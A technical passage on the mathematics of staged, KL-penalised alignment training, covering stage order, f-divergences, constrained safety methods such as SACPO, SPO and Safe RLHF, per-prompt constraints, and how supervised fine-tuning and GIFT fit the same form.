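KL(π_2 ‖ π_0) = KL(π_2 ‖ π_1) + KL(π_1 ‖ π_0) + (average r_1 under π_2 − average r_1 under π_1)/β_1

This step rearranges the identity used to prove the single-stage optimum. The same identity appears in Zhao and colleagues' proof and in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026).

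In the example, the helpfulness stage moves the model 0.081 nats and the safety stage moves it 0.627, a total of 0.708, but the final model is only 0.559 nats from the start. The safety stage brought refusals back, which lowered the average helpfulness reward from 1.305 to 1.155. This drop of 0.150 accounts for the gap between 0.708 and 0.559, apart from rounding. With the stages swapped, the divergences are 0.522 and 0.174. Their sum is 0.697 rather than 0.708, although the starting and final models are the same in both orders.

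When stages push the model in the same direction, adding their divergences underestimates how far it ends up from the start. Two helpfulness stages with divergences of 0.081 and 0.024 nats, which sum to 0.105, produce a model 0.165 nats from the start. A stage that exactly reverses an earlier one brings the model back to a divergence of zero. A finished model close to its pretrained ancestor may therefore have gone through strong training in conflicting directions.

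### A fixed price or a fixed budget

When each stage has a fixed β, the order of the stages doesn't change the final model. If developers instead fix each stage's KL budget in nats, that budget determines β, as in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026). β then depends on the model the stage starts from, and therefore on which stages came before.

Take the two amounts from the example as budgets, 0.081 nats for helpfulness and 0.627 for safety. With helpfulness first, both budgets imply β = 1 and the result is the familiar one. With safety first, they imply different prices:

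| Order | β for helpfulness | β for safety | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, then safety | 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 1.61 | 0.84 | 0.633 | 0.099 | 0.268 |

The harmful response is less common in the starting model than after helpfulness training, so a budget of 0.627 nats suppresses it further. The helpfulness stage then starts from a model that refuses 46% of the time instead of 20%. Raising the odds of an answer fourfold would now take more than the budget of 0.081 nats, so the odds rise by less. The log-probabilities still contain r_1/β_1 + r_2/β_2, but the change of order has changed the weights 1/β_1 and 1/β_2. With the same two rewards and budgets, the final model gives fewer harmful answers and refuses more often.

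Real budgets are averages over many prompts, so the β they imply also depends on which prompts the developers include. Adding prompts on which the reward hardly varies leaves more of the budget for the others, which lowers β for all of them.

For the order of the stages not to matter, the rewards must stay fixed as well as β. If developers train the safety reward model on responses sampled from the current policy, changing the order can change r_2.

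### Why only the logarithm works

The KL divergence belongs to a family called f-divergences. Each member comes from a convex function f with f(1) = 0:

D_f(π, π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) f(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the reverse KL divergence, and f(u) = −log u gives the forward one. Replace the KL penalty with β D_f, and let μ again be the multiplier that makes the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y|x) to zero gives

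r(x,y) − β f′(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + μ = 0

and therefore

**r(x,y) = β f′(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + a constant for the prompt**

*Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this form to extend DPO to other divergences. The form requires a reference model that gives every response some probability, and a function f′ that is invertible and undefined at zero. The last condition ensures that no response gets zero probability. The chi-squared divergence fails this condition because its f′(u) = 2(u − 1) is finite at zero. A response with a low enough reward can then get zero probability, in which case we can't recover from the model how low the reward was.

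For the reverse KL divergence, f′(u) = log u + 1, and the formula reduces to the usual implicit reward. With other divergences, suppose one response doubles in probability in each of two stages while another keeps the same probability. With β = 1, the reward difference between them is f′(2) − f′(1) in each stage. A single stage that quadrupled the first response's probability would need a difference of f′(4) − f′(1).

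| Divergence | f′(u) | Two doublings | One quadrupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | log u + 1 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Forward KL | −1/u | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Jensen-Shannon | log(2u/(1 + u)) | 0.58 | 0.47 |

Only the first row agrees. In the full example, a model trained with a forward KL penalty and β = 1 ends at about 0.55, 0.24 and 0.21 when helpfulness comes before safety, at 0.54, 0.27 and 0.19 in the opposite order, and at 0.67, 0.22 and 0.12 after one stage on the summed reward. Wachi and colleagues also restrict the result to reverse KL, and they attribute this restriction to the rule exp(x + y) = exp(x) exp(y).

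Statisticians had already proved that no other member of the family would do. Bissiri and Walker (2011), in *A definition of conditional probability distribution with non-stochastic information*, asked how to update a probability distribution on information that comes as a loss for each outcome, which plays the role of a negative reward. They required that updating on two pieces of information in turn should give the same result as updating once on the summed loss. Their proof needs only two outcomes:

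1. Write the optimality condition for the first update, for the second, and for the single combined update. In each, take the difference between the two outcomes, which removes the constant.
2. The losses add, so the first two conditions must add up to the third.
3. Let the starting probability of one outcome shrink towards zero. The other outcome's probability then hardly changes, and its terms cancel. What remains is f′(uv) = f′(u) + f′(v) − f′(1) for all positive u and v.
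4. The only continuous functions that turn products into sums in this way are multiples of the logarithm plus a constant. Integrating gives u log u, up to a scale and a term that makes no difference to the divergence.

*A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, 2013) makes this coherence requirement a foundation for Bayesian inference with loss functions instead of likelihoods. *Coherent Information Deletion* (2026) applies the two-outcome argument to removing information, and again only the KL divergence makes successive deletions give the same result as a single combined deletion. For a language model, the corresponding operation would subtract r_i/β_i, undoing stage i regardless of which stages followed it.

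Despite these theorems, reverse KL may not be the best penalty for every purpose. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes alternatives that researchers adopted because reverse KL reduces the variety of a model's responses. Wang and colleagues report that some of these alternatives balance reward and variety better. A developer who switches to one of them can no longer simply add the rewards from each stage.

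### Additivity in recent methods

Rewards also add when models are trained side by side. If one copy of π_0 learns helpfulness and another learns safety, multiplying their probabilities and dividing by π_0 gives the same 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 as training in sequence. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) combines models as they generate text, by raising each model's probabilities to the power of a chosen weight and multiplying the results. If the weights sum to one, the π_0 factors combine into a single π_0, and the result reflects the weighted average of the rewards. Under forward KL, the corresponding rule averages the reciprocals of the probabilities instead.

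Staged preference training relies on additivity more directly. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs*, trained LLaVA models, which answer questions about images, to stop describing things that aren't in the picture. They sorted their preference pairs into 5,000 easy, 9,000 medium and 7,000 hard, trained on each set in turn with β = 0.1, and reset the reference after each. Their derivation gives a final model proportional to π_0 exp((r_1 + r_2 + r_3)/β), which they use to justify splitting one difficult optimisation into three easier ones. They also argue that a fixed reference weakens the later stages. Once the model in training favours the preferred answer in a pair much more strongly than the reference does, the logistic loss is nearly flat and the pair has little further effect.

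The benefit of resetting the reference depended on the order of the data. With sorted pairs, resetting lowered the rate of hallucinated objects on one benchmark from 9.7% to 7.0%. With unsorted pairs, the rate was 9.0% either way. When Li and colleagues reversed the curriculum, the rate rose with each stage, from 10.0% to 11.3% and then 12.3%.

Because the rewards add, the three stages would give the same model in any order if each reached its exact optimum. Li and colleagues' procedure departs from the derivation in at least two ways. They trained for only one pass over each set, so it is unlikely that any stage reached its optimum. Part of their loss also compares the same answer under two different images. These count as two prompts, so the constants log Z don't cancel, and the loss no longer measures only a difference in reward. An easy-to-hard curriculum can help only because of such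 departures.

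## Safety as an explicit constraint between stages

In the three-response example, the safety stage gave the harmful response a reward of −log 12, and the final model still produced it 17% of the time. That rate was a by-product of the chosen reward. A developer may instead know the highest acceptable rate of harm but not which reward would achieve it. With constrained optimisation, the developer sets that rate as a limit and solves for the weight safety needs to meet it.

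### From a minimum level of safety to a multiplier

Let g(x,y) be a safety score, higher for safer responses, and let b be the lowest acceptable average score. The problem is

maximise R(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to G(π) = E[g(x,y)] ≥ b

Every term is an average over prompts. The Lagrangian adds the safety margin to the objective at a price λ, which can't be negative:

L(π, λ) = R(π) + λ (G(π) − b)

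For a fixed λ, maximising L is an ordinary single-stage problem with the reward r + λg, and its solution is the usual exponential reweighting:

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp((r(x,y) + λ g(x,y))/β) / Z_λ(x)

To find the right λ, we define the dual function D(λ) as the highest value L can reach for that λ. Every policy that meets the constraint has G(π) − b ≥ 0, so its L is at least as large as its R. D(λ) is therefore an upper bound on the R of any such policy, and the lowest value of D is the tightest of these bounds. If the policy can be any distribution, the tightest bound is exact under the Slater condition, which requires some policy to have G(π) > b. Wachi and colleagues point out that such a policy is usually easy to find when the constraint is on safety, because it can refuse whatever might be unsafe.

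The value λ\* that minimises D gives the solution. If the reward-tuned model already meets the constraint, λ\* is zero. Otherwise the solution's average safety is exactly b.

Suppose the developer in the example wants the harmful response B to have probability at most 0.10. Let g be −1 for B and 0 for A and C, and let b be −0.10. With β = 1, the dual function is log(1 + 2.4e^(−λ)) + 0.1λ, where 2.4 is B's weight after the helpfulness reward and 1 is the combined weight of A and C.

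| λ | A, helpful and safe | B, helpful and harmful | C, refusal | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.235 | 0.706 | 0.059 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 0.604 | 0.245 | 0.151 | 0.48 |
| 3.07 | 0.720 | 0.100 | 0.180 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.766 | 0.042 | 0.192 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 0.795 | 0.006 | 0.199 | 0.61 |

The minimum is at λ\* = log 21.6, or about 3.07, where B's probability is exactly 0.10. The multiplier is also the rate at which the objective rises as the cap is raised, so moving the cap from 10% to 11% would raise the objective by about 0.03.

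If some policy exceeds the required safety by ξ, λ\* is at most the optimal R minus that policy's R, all divided by ξ. In the example, a policy that gives A 80% of the time and refuses otherwise has an R of 0 and exceeds the requirement by 0.1, so λ\* is at most about 4.1. With a cap of zero, no policy could exceed the requirement, and no finite multiplier would be enough.

### The closest model that meets the constraint

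The identity used to prove the single-stage optimum gives the same problem a simpler description. Let π_r be the optimal policy for the reward alone. For any policy π,

R(π) = β E[log Z(x)] − β KL(π ‖ π_r)

Only the last term depends on π, so maximising R under the safety constraint means minimising the distance from π_r under that constraint:

**minimise KL(π ‖ π_r) subject to G(π) ≥ b**

The best constrained model is the one closest to the reward-tuned model among all those that are safe enough. Written in terms of π_r, it is

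π\*(y|x) = π_r(y|x) exp(λ\* g(x,y)/β) / Y(x)

where Y(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. This is Theorem 1 of Wachi and colleagues. It means that a safety stage needs only the reward-tuned model and the safety score, and doesn't have to use the original reward again. In the example, the cap lowers R from 1.22 to 0.41, and the loss of 0.81 equals the capped model's divergence from π_r in nats.

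Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, extend this form. In one of their methods, the only objective is to stay close to the initial model, and every reward becomes a constraint with its own threshold. Training adjusts the multipliers, which serve as the weights of the rewards. The researchers used thresholds because a reward model's score stops tracking quality once a policy has pushed it past a certain point.

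### A cap before or after the reward

The constrained optimum is a reweighting of the reward-tuned model, so training on the reward first and then imposing the cap solves the joint problem exactly, while the opposite order does not.

| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward first | 0.235 | 0.706 | 0.059 |
| then the cap | 0.720 | 0.100 | 0.180 |
| Cap first | 0.450 | 0.100 | 0.450 |
| then the reward | 0.679 | 0.151 | 0.170 |

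When the cap comes first, the closest model to the original that satisfies it gives B 10% and splits the remaining 90% equally between A and C, because they started out equally likely. The helpfulness stage then multiplies the weights of A and B by four. A and B both gain at the expense of refusals, and B ends up at 15%, above the 10% limit.

The failure occurs because the multiplier needed to meet the constraint depends on the starting model. Bringing B down to 10% takes a multiplier of log 13.5, or 2.60, from the original model and 3.07 from the helpful model. If the developer used 3.07 in both orders, both would end at 0.72, 0.10 and 0.18. Steps with fixed weights commute, but steps with hard constraints, like those with fixed KL budgets, do not.

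A developer who does safety training first would have to reduce B to 6.5% so that the helpfulness stage brings it back up to 10%. Choosing that target requires knowing the helpfulness reward in advance. Alternatively, the developer can impose the cap again at the end, which adds 0.47 to the multiplier of 2.60 and brings the model to the joint optimum. A model that passes a safety test in the middle of the pipeline may still fail it after a later stage that rewards harmful and harmless answers equally.

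### SACPO: two rounds of preference tuning

Wachi and colleagues turned Theorem 1 into a training method called SACPO (stepwise alignment for constrained policy optimisation). SACPO first runs DPO on helpfulness comparisons with penalty strength β, then on safety comparisons with the resulting model as the reference and penalty strength β/λ. The two datasets don't have to share prompts. Either stage can instead use KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), which learns from single responses marked as desirable or undesirable.

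Wachi and colleagues tried a range of values for β/λ rather than finding λ\*. They considered adjusting λ during training but judged evaluations of a language model's safety too noisy to guide the updates. To reduce computation, they also trained one model with a deliberately large λ and averaged its parameters with those of the helpful model in several proportions. This gave a better combination of helpfulness and safety than averaging two models trained separately on the two goals.

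The theory also gives upper bounds on the loss in the objective and the shortfall in safety caused by errors in the learned reward, the learned safety score and λ. Both bounds contain the factor exp(2Γ/β), where Γ combines the three errors. With β = 0.1, a combined error of 0.1 gives a factor of about 7, and an error of 0.5 gives about 22,000. Exponential growth is to be expected, since the optimal policy exponentiates the reward, including any errors in it. These are worst-case bounds, and they assume that reward and safety are both linear functions of the same features. The bound on the safety shortfall also assumes that the model passes the safety test according to the learned safety score.

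Wachi and colleagues trained a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, an early open assistant model, on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 pairs of responses with separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's, judging helpfulness on 129 harmless prompts and safety on 83 provocative ones. The researchers used separate prompts because, in early tests, GPT-4 had given safe models higher helpfulness ratings than people did.

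When the model was trained for helpfulness first, the safety stage made it much more harmless and slightly less helpful. It scored higher than Safe RLHF, an earlier constrained method, on both measures. Changing β/λ shifted the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, as the formula predicts. KTO worked much worse than DPO for the safety stage, a problem Wachi and colleagues left for future work.

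Reversing the order of the stages gave broadly similar models, but the gaps between them varied by setting and were most noticeable when safety came first and β/λ was 0.01. Wachi and colleagues said they had no definitive explanation, but suspected that the gaps came from limits on what the model can represent or from imperfect optimisation by DPO.

The settings may account for part of the gap. The first stage had a β of 0.1 when helpfulness came first and 0.01 when safety came first. In the run with the noticeable gap, the helpfulness stage therefore had a penalty strength of 0.01, compared with 0.1 in every helpfulness-first run. Helpfulness counted ten times as much in that run, so the commutative law doesn't imply that it would match any of the others. The samples are also small, so for a win rate of 70%, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points with 129 prompts and 10 with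 83.

### SPO: adding earlier rewards again

SACPO relies on the second stage to preserve what the first one taught. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, don't take this for granted. In each round of their method, SPO, the model maximises a new reward while staying close to the previous model and keeping the average of each earlier reward above a threshold. For two rounds, the solution is

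π_2(y|x) ∝ π_1(y|x) exp((α R_1(x,y) + R_2(x,y))/β)

where α is the multiplier for the first reward. The model π_1 already contains R_1/β, so in exact terms the first reward ends up with a total weight of (1 + α)/β. In the main experiments α was 0.1, which makes the first reward count 10% more than it would with plain sequential DPO. Because Lou and colleagues fixed α in advance, those experiments didn't enforce any particular threshold. They also propose adjusting α during training to hold the earlier reward near a chosen level.

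The training loss computes R_1 from the log-ratio between π_1 and the model before it. The extra term makes the update larger when the two goals agree about a pair of responses and smaller when they conflict.

Lou and colleagues used Llama 2 models to compare SPO with sequential DPO, which is the same procedure with α set to zero. To make the goals conflict, they added refusals, which are harmless but unhelpful, to one version of the PKU-SafeRLHF data. The table shows how often GPT-4 scored SPO's response higher on two test sets for each goal.

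| Model and data | Training order | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, with added refusals | helpfulness, then harmlessness | 81.5%, 78.0% | 41.9%, 40.5% |
| 13B, with added refusals | helpfulness, then harmlessness | 81.5%, 81.5% | 57.5%, 54.3% |
| 7B, original data | harmlessness, then helpfulness | 53.1%, 56.3% | 76.9%, 76.2% |

SPO's largest gains are always on the goal that came first. At 7B with the added refusals, it loses to sequential DPO on harmlessness, the goal that came last. Both results are expected from a method that gives the earlier reward more weight. At 13B, however, SPO wins on both goals. Lou and colleagues explain that sequential DPO had made this model give extremely simple, harmless replies. Their harmlessness score also covered language quality and understanding of the request, so such replies could lose even when they were safe.

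The extra weight also prevented unnecessary refusals. On 200 safe questions, the 7B model trained with sequential DPO refused 62.5% of the time after one pass over the harmlessness data and between 30.5% and 46% after later passes. The SPO model never refused. In another test, four successive rounds each rewarded a different special token. The SPO model produced all four tokens in 50.3% of responses, while the sequential DPO model never produced all four. If every stage had reached its optimum, sequential DPO would have kept the earlier tokens, since the later comparisons didn't favour responses without them. Additivity alone doesn't explain why a 10% increase in weight makes such a surprisingly large difference.

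### Finding the multiplier during training

The constrained approach to language models goes back to *Safe RLHF* (2023). It uses a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. As *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes, the cost model learns both from comparisons and from labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe, so a positive cost means unsafe. Training then alternates between updating the language model with PPO, on reward minus λ times cost, and updating λ. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that process images, gives the update for λ as

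log λ_new = log λ + α λ J

where α is a learning rate and J is a moving average of the cost model's scores, measured against the limit. If the model is too harmful on average, λ rises and harm costs more. If the model is safer than required, λ falls. In an early run on Alpaca-7B, *BeaverTails* (2023) found that the whole distribution of costs moved down. The same cost model had guided the training and measured the result.

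Alternating updates to the model and λ can make both oscillate. λ keeps rising while the model is too harmful, so by the time the model is safe enough, λ is too high. The model then overcorrects, λ falls too far, and the cycle repeats. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, point out that the usual convergence guarantees apply to the average of all the models produced during training, whereas developers release the last one.

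They show the problem with a single prompt and two responses. The unsafe response has the higher reward, the constraint allows it up to 30% of the time, and the reference model already produces it exactly 30% of the time. The reference model is therefore already optimal, but the standard updates oscillate and never reach that optimum. They fix this by replacing the current gradient for λ, g_t, with 2g_t − g_{t−1}, which extrapolates where the model is heading. They prove that the last policy approaches the optimum at a geometric rate if the policy can be any distribution, and that a real network reaches a neighbourhood of the optimum whose size depends on its approximation errors.

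On Alpaca-7B, the extrapolated version met the safety constraint and scored higher on both reward and safety than the standard method. Li, Ju and Shroff deliberately chose large step sizes that make the standard method unstable, so the experiment shows that the extrapolated version is more robust to poor settings, but not how much it would help with well-chosen ones.

Another way to avoid oscillation is to find λ\* before training starts. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, use the fact that the dual function depends only on the reference model:

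D(λ) = β E_x log E_{y∼π_ref} [exp((r(x,y) + λ(g(x,y) − b))/β)]

This function is convex in λ, so a simple search finds its minimum. One can estimate the function at any λ by sampling responses from the reference model and scoring them once. Huang and colleagues used 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. After the search, the model needs only one ordinary training run, with the reward r + λ\*g. The estimate can be unreliable when β is small. At β = 0.1, a response with a reward higher by 1 counts 22,000 times as much in the average, so a few high-reward samples can dominate it.

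Huang and colleagues define b as a required improvement over the reference model rather than an absolute level. Terms that depend only on the prompt then cancel, so implicit rewards can replace explicit ones. A variant of their method uses DPO to train one model on helpfulness and another on safety, takes r and g from the models' log-ratios, and combines them using the λ\* obtained from the dual function.

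To test the predictions, they chose eight safety margins between −1.4 and 5.4, computed the multiplier for each and trained a model with it. The measured improvements were close to the predicted ones, and the models nearly satisfied the constraints. As with BeaverTails, the same cost model supplied both the training signal and the measurements, so the result shows that the optimisation worked as predicted but doesn't establish that the models were safe by an independent standard.

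The prediction treats the policy as an arbitrary distribution, which a real network may not be able to match. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, therefore return to an iterative method that trains the language model to maximise the Lagrangian for the current λ before updating λ. They prove that this method finds the best constrained policy up to a parametrisation gap, which is the difference between what the network can represent and what an arbitrary distribution could achieve. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains models to write database queries, similarly proves that the error from using multipliers depends mainly on this gap and is zero if the gap is zero.

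### One price for harm and one average over prompts

All these methods lead to the same form of solution, in which safety is a finite term in the reward, traded against helpfulness at the same rate on every prompt. In the capped example, producing the harmful response lowers the reward by 3.07 units. If the harmful answer to another prompt is 4 units more helpful than the safe one, its combined reward is still higher. The constraint only limits how often harmful answers are produced overall.

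The average also doesn't show which prompts lead to harm. Suppose the 10% cap applies to the average over several equally common prompts, and only the original prompt has a harmful response.

| Prompts | Harm on the original prompt | λ\* |
|---|---|---|
| the original prompt alone | 10% | 3.07 |
| one harmless prompt added | 20% | 2.26 |
| nine harmless prompts added | 71% | 0 |

In the last row, the helpful model satisfies the constraint without any safety training. It gives the harmful answer 71% of the time on one prompt in ten, which averages 7.1% over all prompts. Like an average KL budget, the constraint depends on the mix of prompts, so adding harmless prompts relaxes it without changing b.

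When costs are scored on a continuous scale, a model can also meet a limit on the average cost by making safe responses even safer while still producing a few very harmful ones. For example, if the average must not exceed zero, nine responses with a cost of −1 offset one with a cost of 9.

### Larger multipliers and their cost in refusals

The obvious response is to raise λ above λ\*. With λ = 6, the example model gives the harmful answer 0.6% of the time, and refusals rise from 18% to 20%. Refusals can't rise much further, because A remains four times as likely as a refusal.

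In the exact solution, a large multiplier does no harm on prompts where every response is equally safe, because g then has no effect on the odds. The harm comes from errors in g, which λ magnifies. Suppose the safety model mistakenly scores a good answer to a harmless prompt 0.5 below a refusal. This reduces the odds of answering by a factor of 4.6 when λ = 3.07, and by a factor of 148 when λ = 10. Wachi and colleagues note that Safe RLHF often produces exaggerated safety behaviour, in which the model gives harmless but unhelpful responses.

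A larger penalty also does not reliably remove the worst cases in trained networks. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) examined the whole distribution of violations in a task where a small model ranks text passages by relevance. Larger fixed penalties reduced the average violation and the moderate ones, but the largest remained. Tightening an average constraint had the same limitation. Models met the requirement by a wide margin on easy examples and failed badly on hard ones.

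### A constraint for every prompt

Hounie and colleagues instead require every training example to meet the constraint. Each example has its own multiplier, which rises only if that example violates its limit. In the exact solution, λ\* becomes a function λ\*(x) of the prompt. In the previous example, a 10% cap on each prompt would therefore keep harm on the original prompt at or below 10%, however many harmless prompts the developer added. But the weight on harm then differs between prompts, so no single combined reward of the form r + λg describes what the model has learned across all of them.

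For safety, they start from a helpful but unsafe 7-billion-parameter Llama model and look for the model closest to it whose probability of refusing is above one threshold on every unsafe prompt and, to limit unnecessary refusals, below another on every safe prompt. The Lagrangian method has no general guarantee for neural networks, so they add a quadratic penalty on violations. They compare this approach with one that uses a single learned multiplier for an average constraint and one that uses a fixed penalty.

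| Method | Average violation in the worst 5% of cases | Divergence from the helpful model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 0.32 | 1.9 |
| Constraint on the average | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Constraint on every example | 0.09 | 0.19 |

The individual constraints gave smaller violations and kept the model closer to the helpful model. A single multiplier has to be high enough for the hard prompts, so it changes the model more than necessary on the easy ones. With individual constraints, the model refused all the harmful prompts in a held-out set, while its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5%. Reaching the same refusal rate with an average constraint or with existing methods lowered the win rate by 9%.

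The constraints apply only to the training examples, and Hounie and colleagues leave bounds for new prompts to future work. In their tests, the improvement carried over to prompts from another dataset, where a classifier judged 96% of the responses harmless, compared with 53% to 78% for the average constraints. The definition of safety is also narrow. Only a refusal counts as acceptable on an unsafe prompt, so a helpful and safe answer such as A doesn't meet the requirement.

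Some prompts may have limits that no reasonable model can meet, for instance because a label is wrong. Hounie and colleagues therefore also let the method relax individual limits, with a penalty that grows with the square of the relaxation. This brought the model still closer to the helpful one, but the share of harmless responses fell to 77% with a high penalty and to 60% with a lower one.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two other methods that keep the constraint on the whole distribution but make it stricter than an average. HC-RLHF replaces the average constraint with a guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD places a condition on the entire distribution of costs. A high-confidence guarantee addresses the uncertainty in estimating safety from a limited sample, which is a different problem from harm concentrated on a few prompts.

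Constraints can also be enforced while the model generates text, without changing its parameters. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) aims for responses that are safe with probability one instead of on average. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) sets up a separate constrained problem, with its own multipliers, for each prompt and each partial response. Each problem has a unique best policy, but solving for the multipliers at each step of generation would take too much computation.

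## Whether supervised fine-tuning fits the same form

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first after pretraining, but it has neither a reward nor a KL penalty. It minimises the average of −log π(y|x) over a set of demonstrations. If the demonstrators' responses follow a distribution q(y|x), the average loss for a prompt is

−Σ_y q(y|x) log π(y|x) = KL(q ‖ π) + H(q)

where H(q), the entropy of q, doesn't depend on the model. The loss is lowest when π equals q, whatever model π_0 the training started from.

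The result of supervised fine-tuning, q, can still be written as an exponential reweighting of π_0, because a KL-penalised stage with the reward r = β log(q/π_0) would produce q. But this holds for any change, even a random one, between two distributions that give every response some probability. Describing fine-tuning this way is therefore informative only if the reward reflects something the demonstrators value.

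Suppose that in the three-response example, the demonstrators give A (helpful and safe) 70% of the time, B (helpful but harmful) 10% and C (a refusal) 20%. With β = 1, the implied reward depends heavily on the starting model:

| Starting probabilities of A, B, C | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 1.25 | −1.79 | 0 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.13 | 0 | 0.69 |

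In the second row, the demonstrators' most common answer has the lowest reward because the starting model gives it even more often than they do. The implied reward measures how the starting model must change to match the demonstrators, not which answers they prefer.

The order of stages therefore matters even with a fixed β. If the helpfulness stage comes first, fine-tuning to the optimum erases its effect and leaves 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20. If fine-tuning comes first, the helpfulness stage then produces 0.82, 0.12 and 0.06. Real fine-tuning doesn't completely erase the effect of the starting model, which is why Olmo 3's Instruct models could benefit from starting at the Think model.

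### GIFT and the limit of infinite reward

Zhao and colleagues treat ordinary fine-tuning as a KL-penalised stage whose reward is infinitely strong. They work one token at a time. At each position in a demonstration, the demonstrated token y\* gets a reward of 1 and every other token gets 0. Their constant β multiplies the reward, so it is an inverse temperature and corresponds to 1/β in the notation used so far. With η in its place, the objective is

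F_η(π) = η π(y\*) − KL(π ‖ π_0)

where π and π_0 are now distributions over the next token. The optimum is

π_1(y\*) = e^η π_0(y\*)/Z, and π_1(y) = π_0(y)/Z for every other token, with Z = 1 + (e^η − 1) π_0(y\*)

This is equivalent to adding η to the demonstrated token's logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability. The other tokens keep their odds relative to each other. GIFT trains the model towards π_1, whereas ordinary fine-tuning trains it towards a probability of 1 on the demonstrated token.

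The method rests on the earlier result that two stages with the same reward can do the work of one if their strengths add up. If η_total is the strength intended for the whole pipeline, the second stage takes π_1 as its reference model and maximises

(η_total − η) π(y\*) − KL(π ‖ π_1)

Suppose the demonstrated token starts at a probability of 0.2 and the total strength is log 100. A first stage with η = log 20 raises the token's odds from 1:4 to 5:1. The second stage multiplies the odds by the remaining factor of 5, giving 25:1, the same as a single stage with η = log 100.

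As η goes to infinity, π_1(y\*) goes to 1 and every other token's probability goes to 0. The divergence KL(π ‖ π_1) is then infinite for any policy that uses another token, so the second stage can't change the policy. Zhao and colleagues identify ordinary fine-tuning with this limit and argue that it collapses the model onto the demonstrations, leaving reinforcement learning too little to explore.

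This argument assumes a single demonstrated continuation for each context. If demonstrators continue the same text differently, the optimum of ordinary fine-tuning is q, the distribution of their continuations. The implied reward is then log(q/π_0), which is finite for every response they might give. Most datasets contain only one response per prompt, but a network shares its parameters between prompts, so similar prompts act partly as repeated demonstrations. Full collapse would require the model to memorise individual responses.

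To test GIFT, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two base models for six passes over 10,000 mathematics solutions written by DeepSeek R1. They then trained every version with the same reinforcement learning on 10,000 other problems. The table shows average accuracy afterwards.

| Fine-tuning method | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics and code | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics and code | Qwen2.5-7B, general knowledge | Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge |
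|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.06% | 34.12% | 59.78% | 46.97% |
| GIFT | 59.55% | 39.07% | 64.10% | 55.24% |

GIFT gained 4.49 points for Qwen on six mathematics and code tests. About half of that gain comes from two AIME competitions of 30 problems each, so that half depends on a few questions. Zhao and colleagues also chose η, 20 for Qwen and 10 for Llama, from a pilot sweep scored on mathematics benchmarks. That choice could more easily explain the gains in mathematics than those on four general-knowledge tests.

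**The size of these gains is puzzling given the formula.** With η = 20, e^η is about 485 million. If the base model gives the demonstrated token a probability of 1%, GIFT's target for it is 0.9999998, almost the same as the ordinary target of 1. The two targets differ substantially only when the base model gives the token a probability of a few in a billion or less. With η = 10, that threshold is about 5 in 100,000. The measured divergences from the base model were also nearly equal. On Qwen they were 0.39 nats for GIFT and 0.40 for ordinary fine-tuning, and on Llama both were 0.59. Mixing 1% of the base model's distribution into the ordinary target usually leaves far more probability on the other tokens than GIFT does, yet it improved Qwen's average by only 0.4 points.

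Evidence that GIFT preserves variety is also mixed. Before reinforcement learning, Zhao and colleagues measured how often at least one of eight attempts solved a mathematics problem. For Qwen, the rate was 63.2% with GIFT and 58.0% with ordinary fine-tuning, although GIFT was slightly behind on single attempts. For Llama, the rates were nearly equal, at 44.9% and 44.3%, but GIFT still had a large advantage after reinforcement learning. The Qwen model with ordinary fine-tuning hadn't collapsed onto one answer per problem, since its rate rose from 46.6% with one attempt to 58.0% with eight. The experiments support GIFT as a starting point for reinforcement learning more clearly than they support the collapse explanation.

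### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is close to optimal for that reward. For a KL-penalised stage, this means looking for the reward whose best policy makes the demonstrations most likely:

maximise E_{y∼q}[log π_r(y|x)], where π_r(y|x) = π_0(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x)

If r can be any function, π_r can be any distribution over the responses that have nonzero probability under π_0. The problem then has the same solution as ordinary fine-tuning, π_r = q, and the reward is β log(q/π_0) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The two approaches can differ only if something restricts the reward or keeps training from reaching the optimum.

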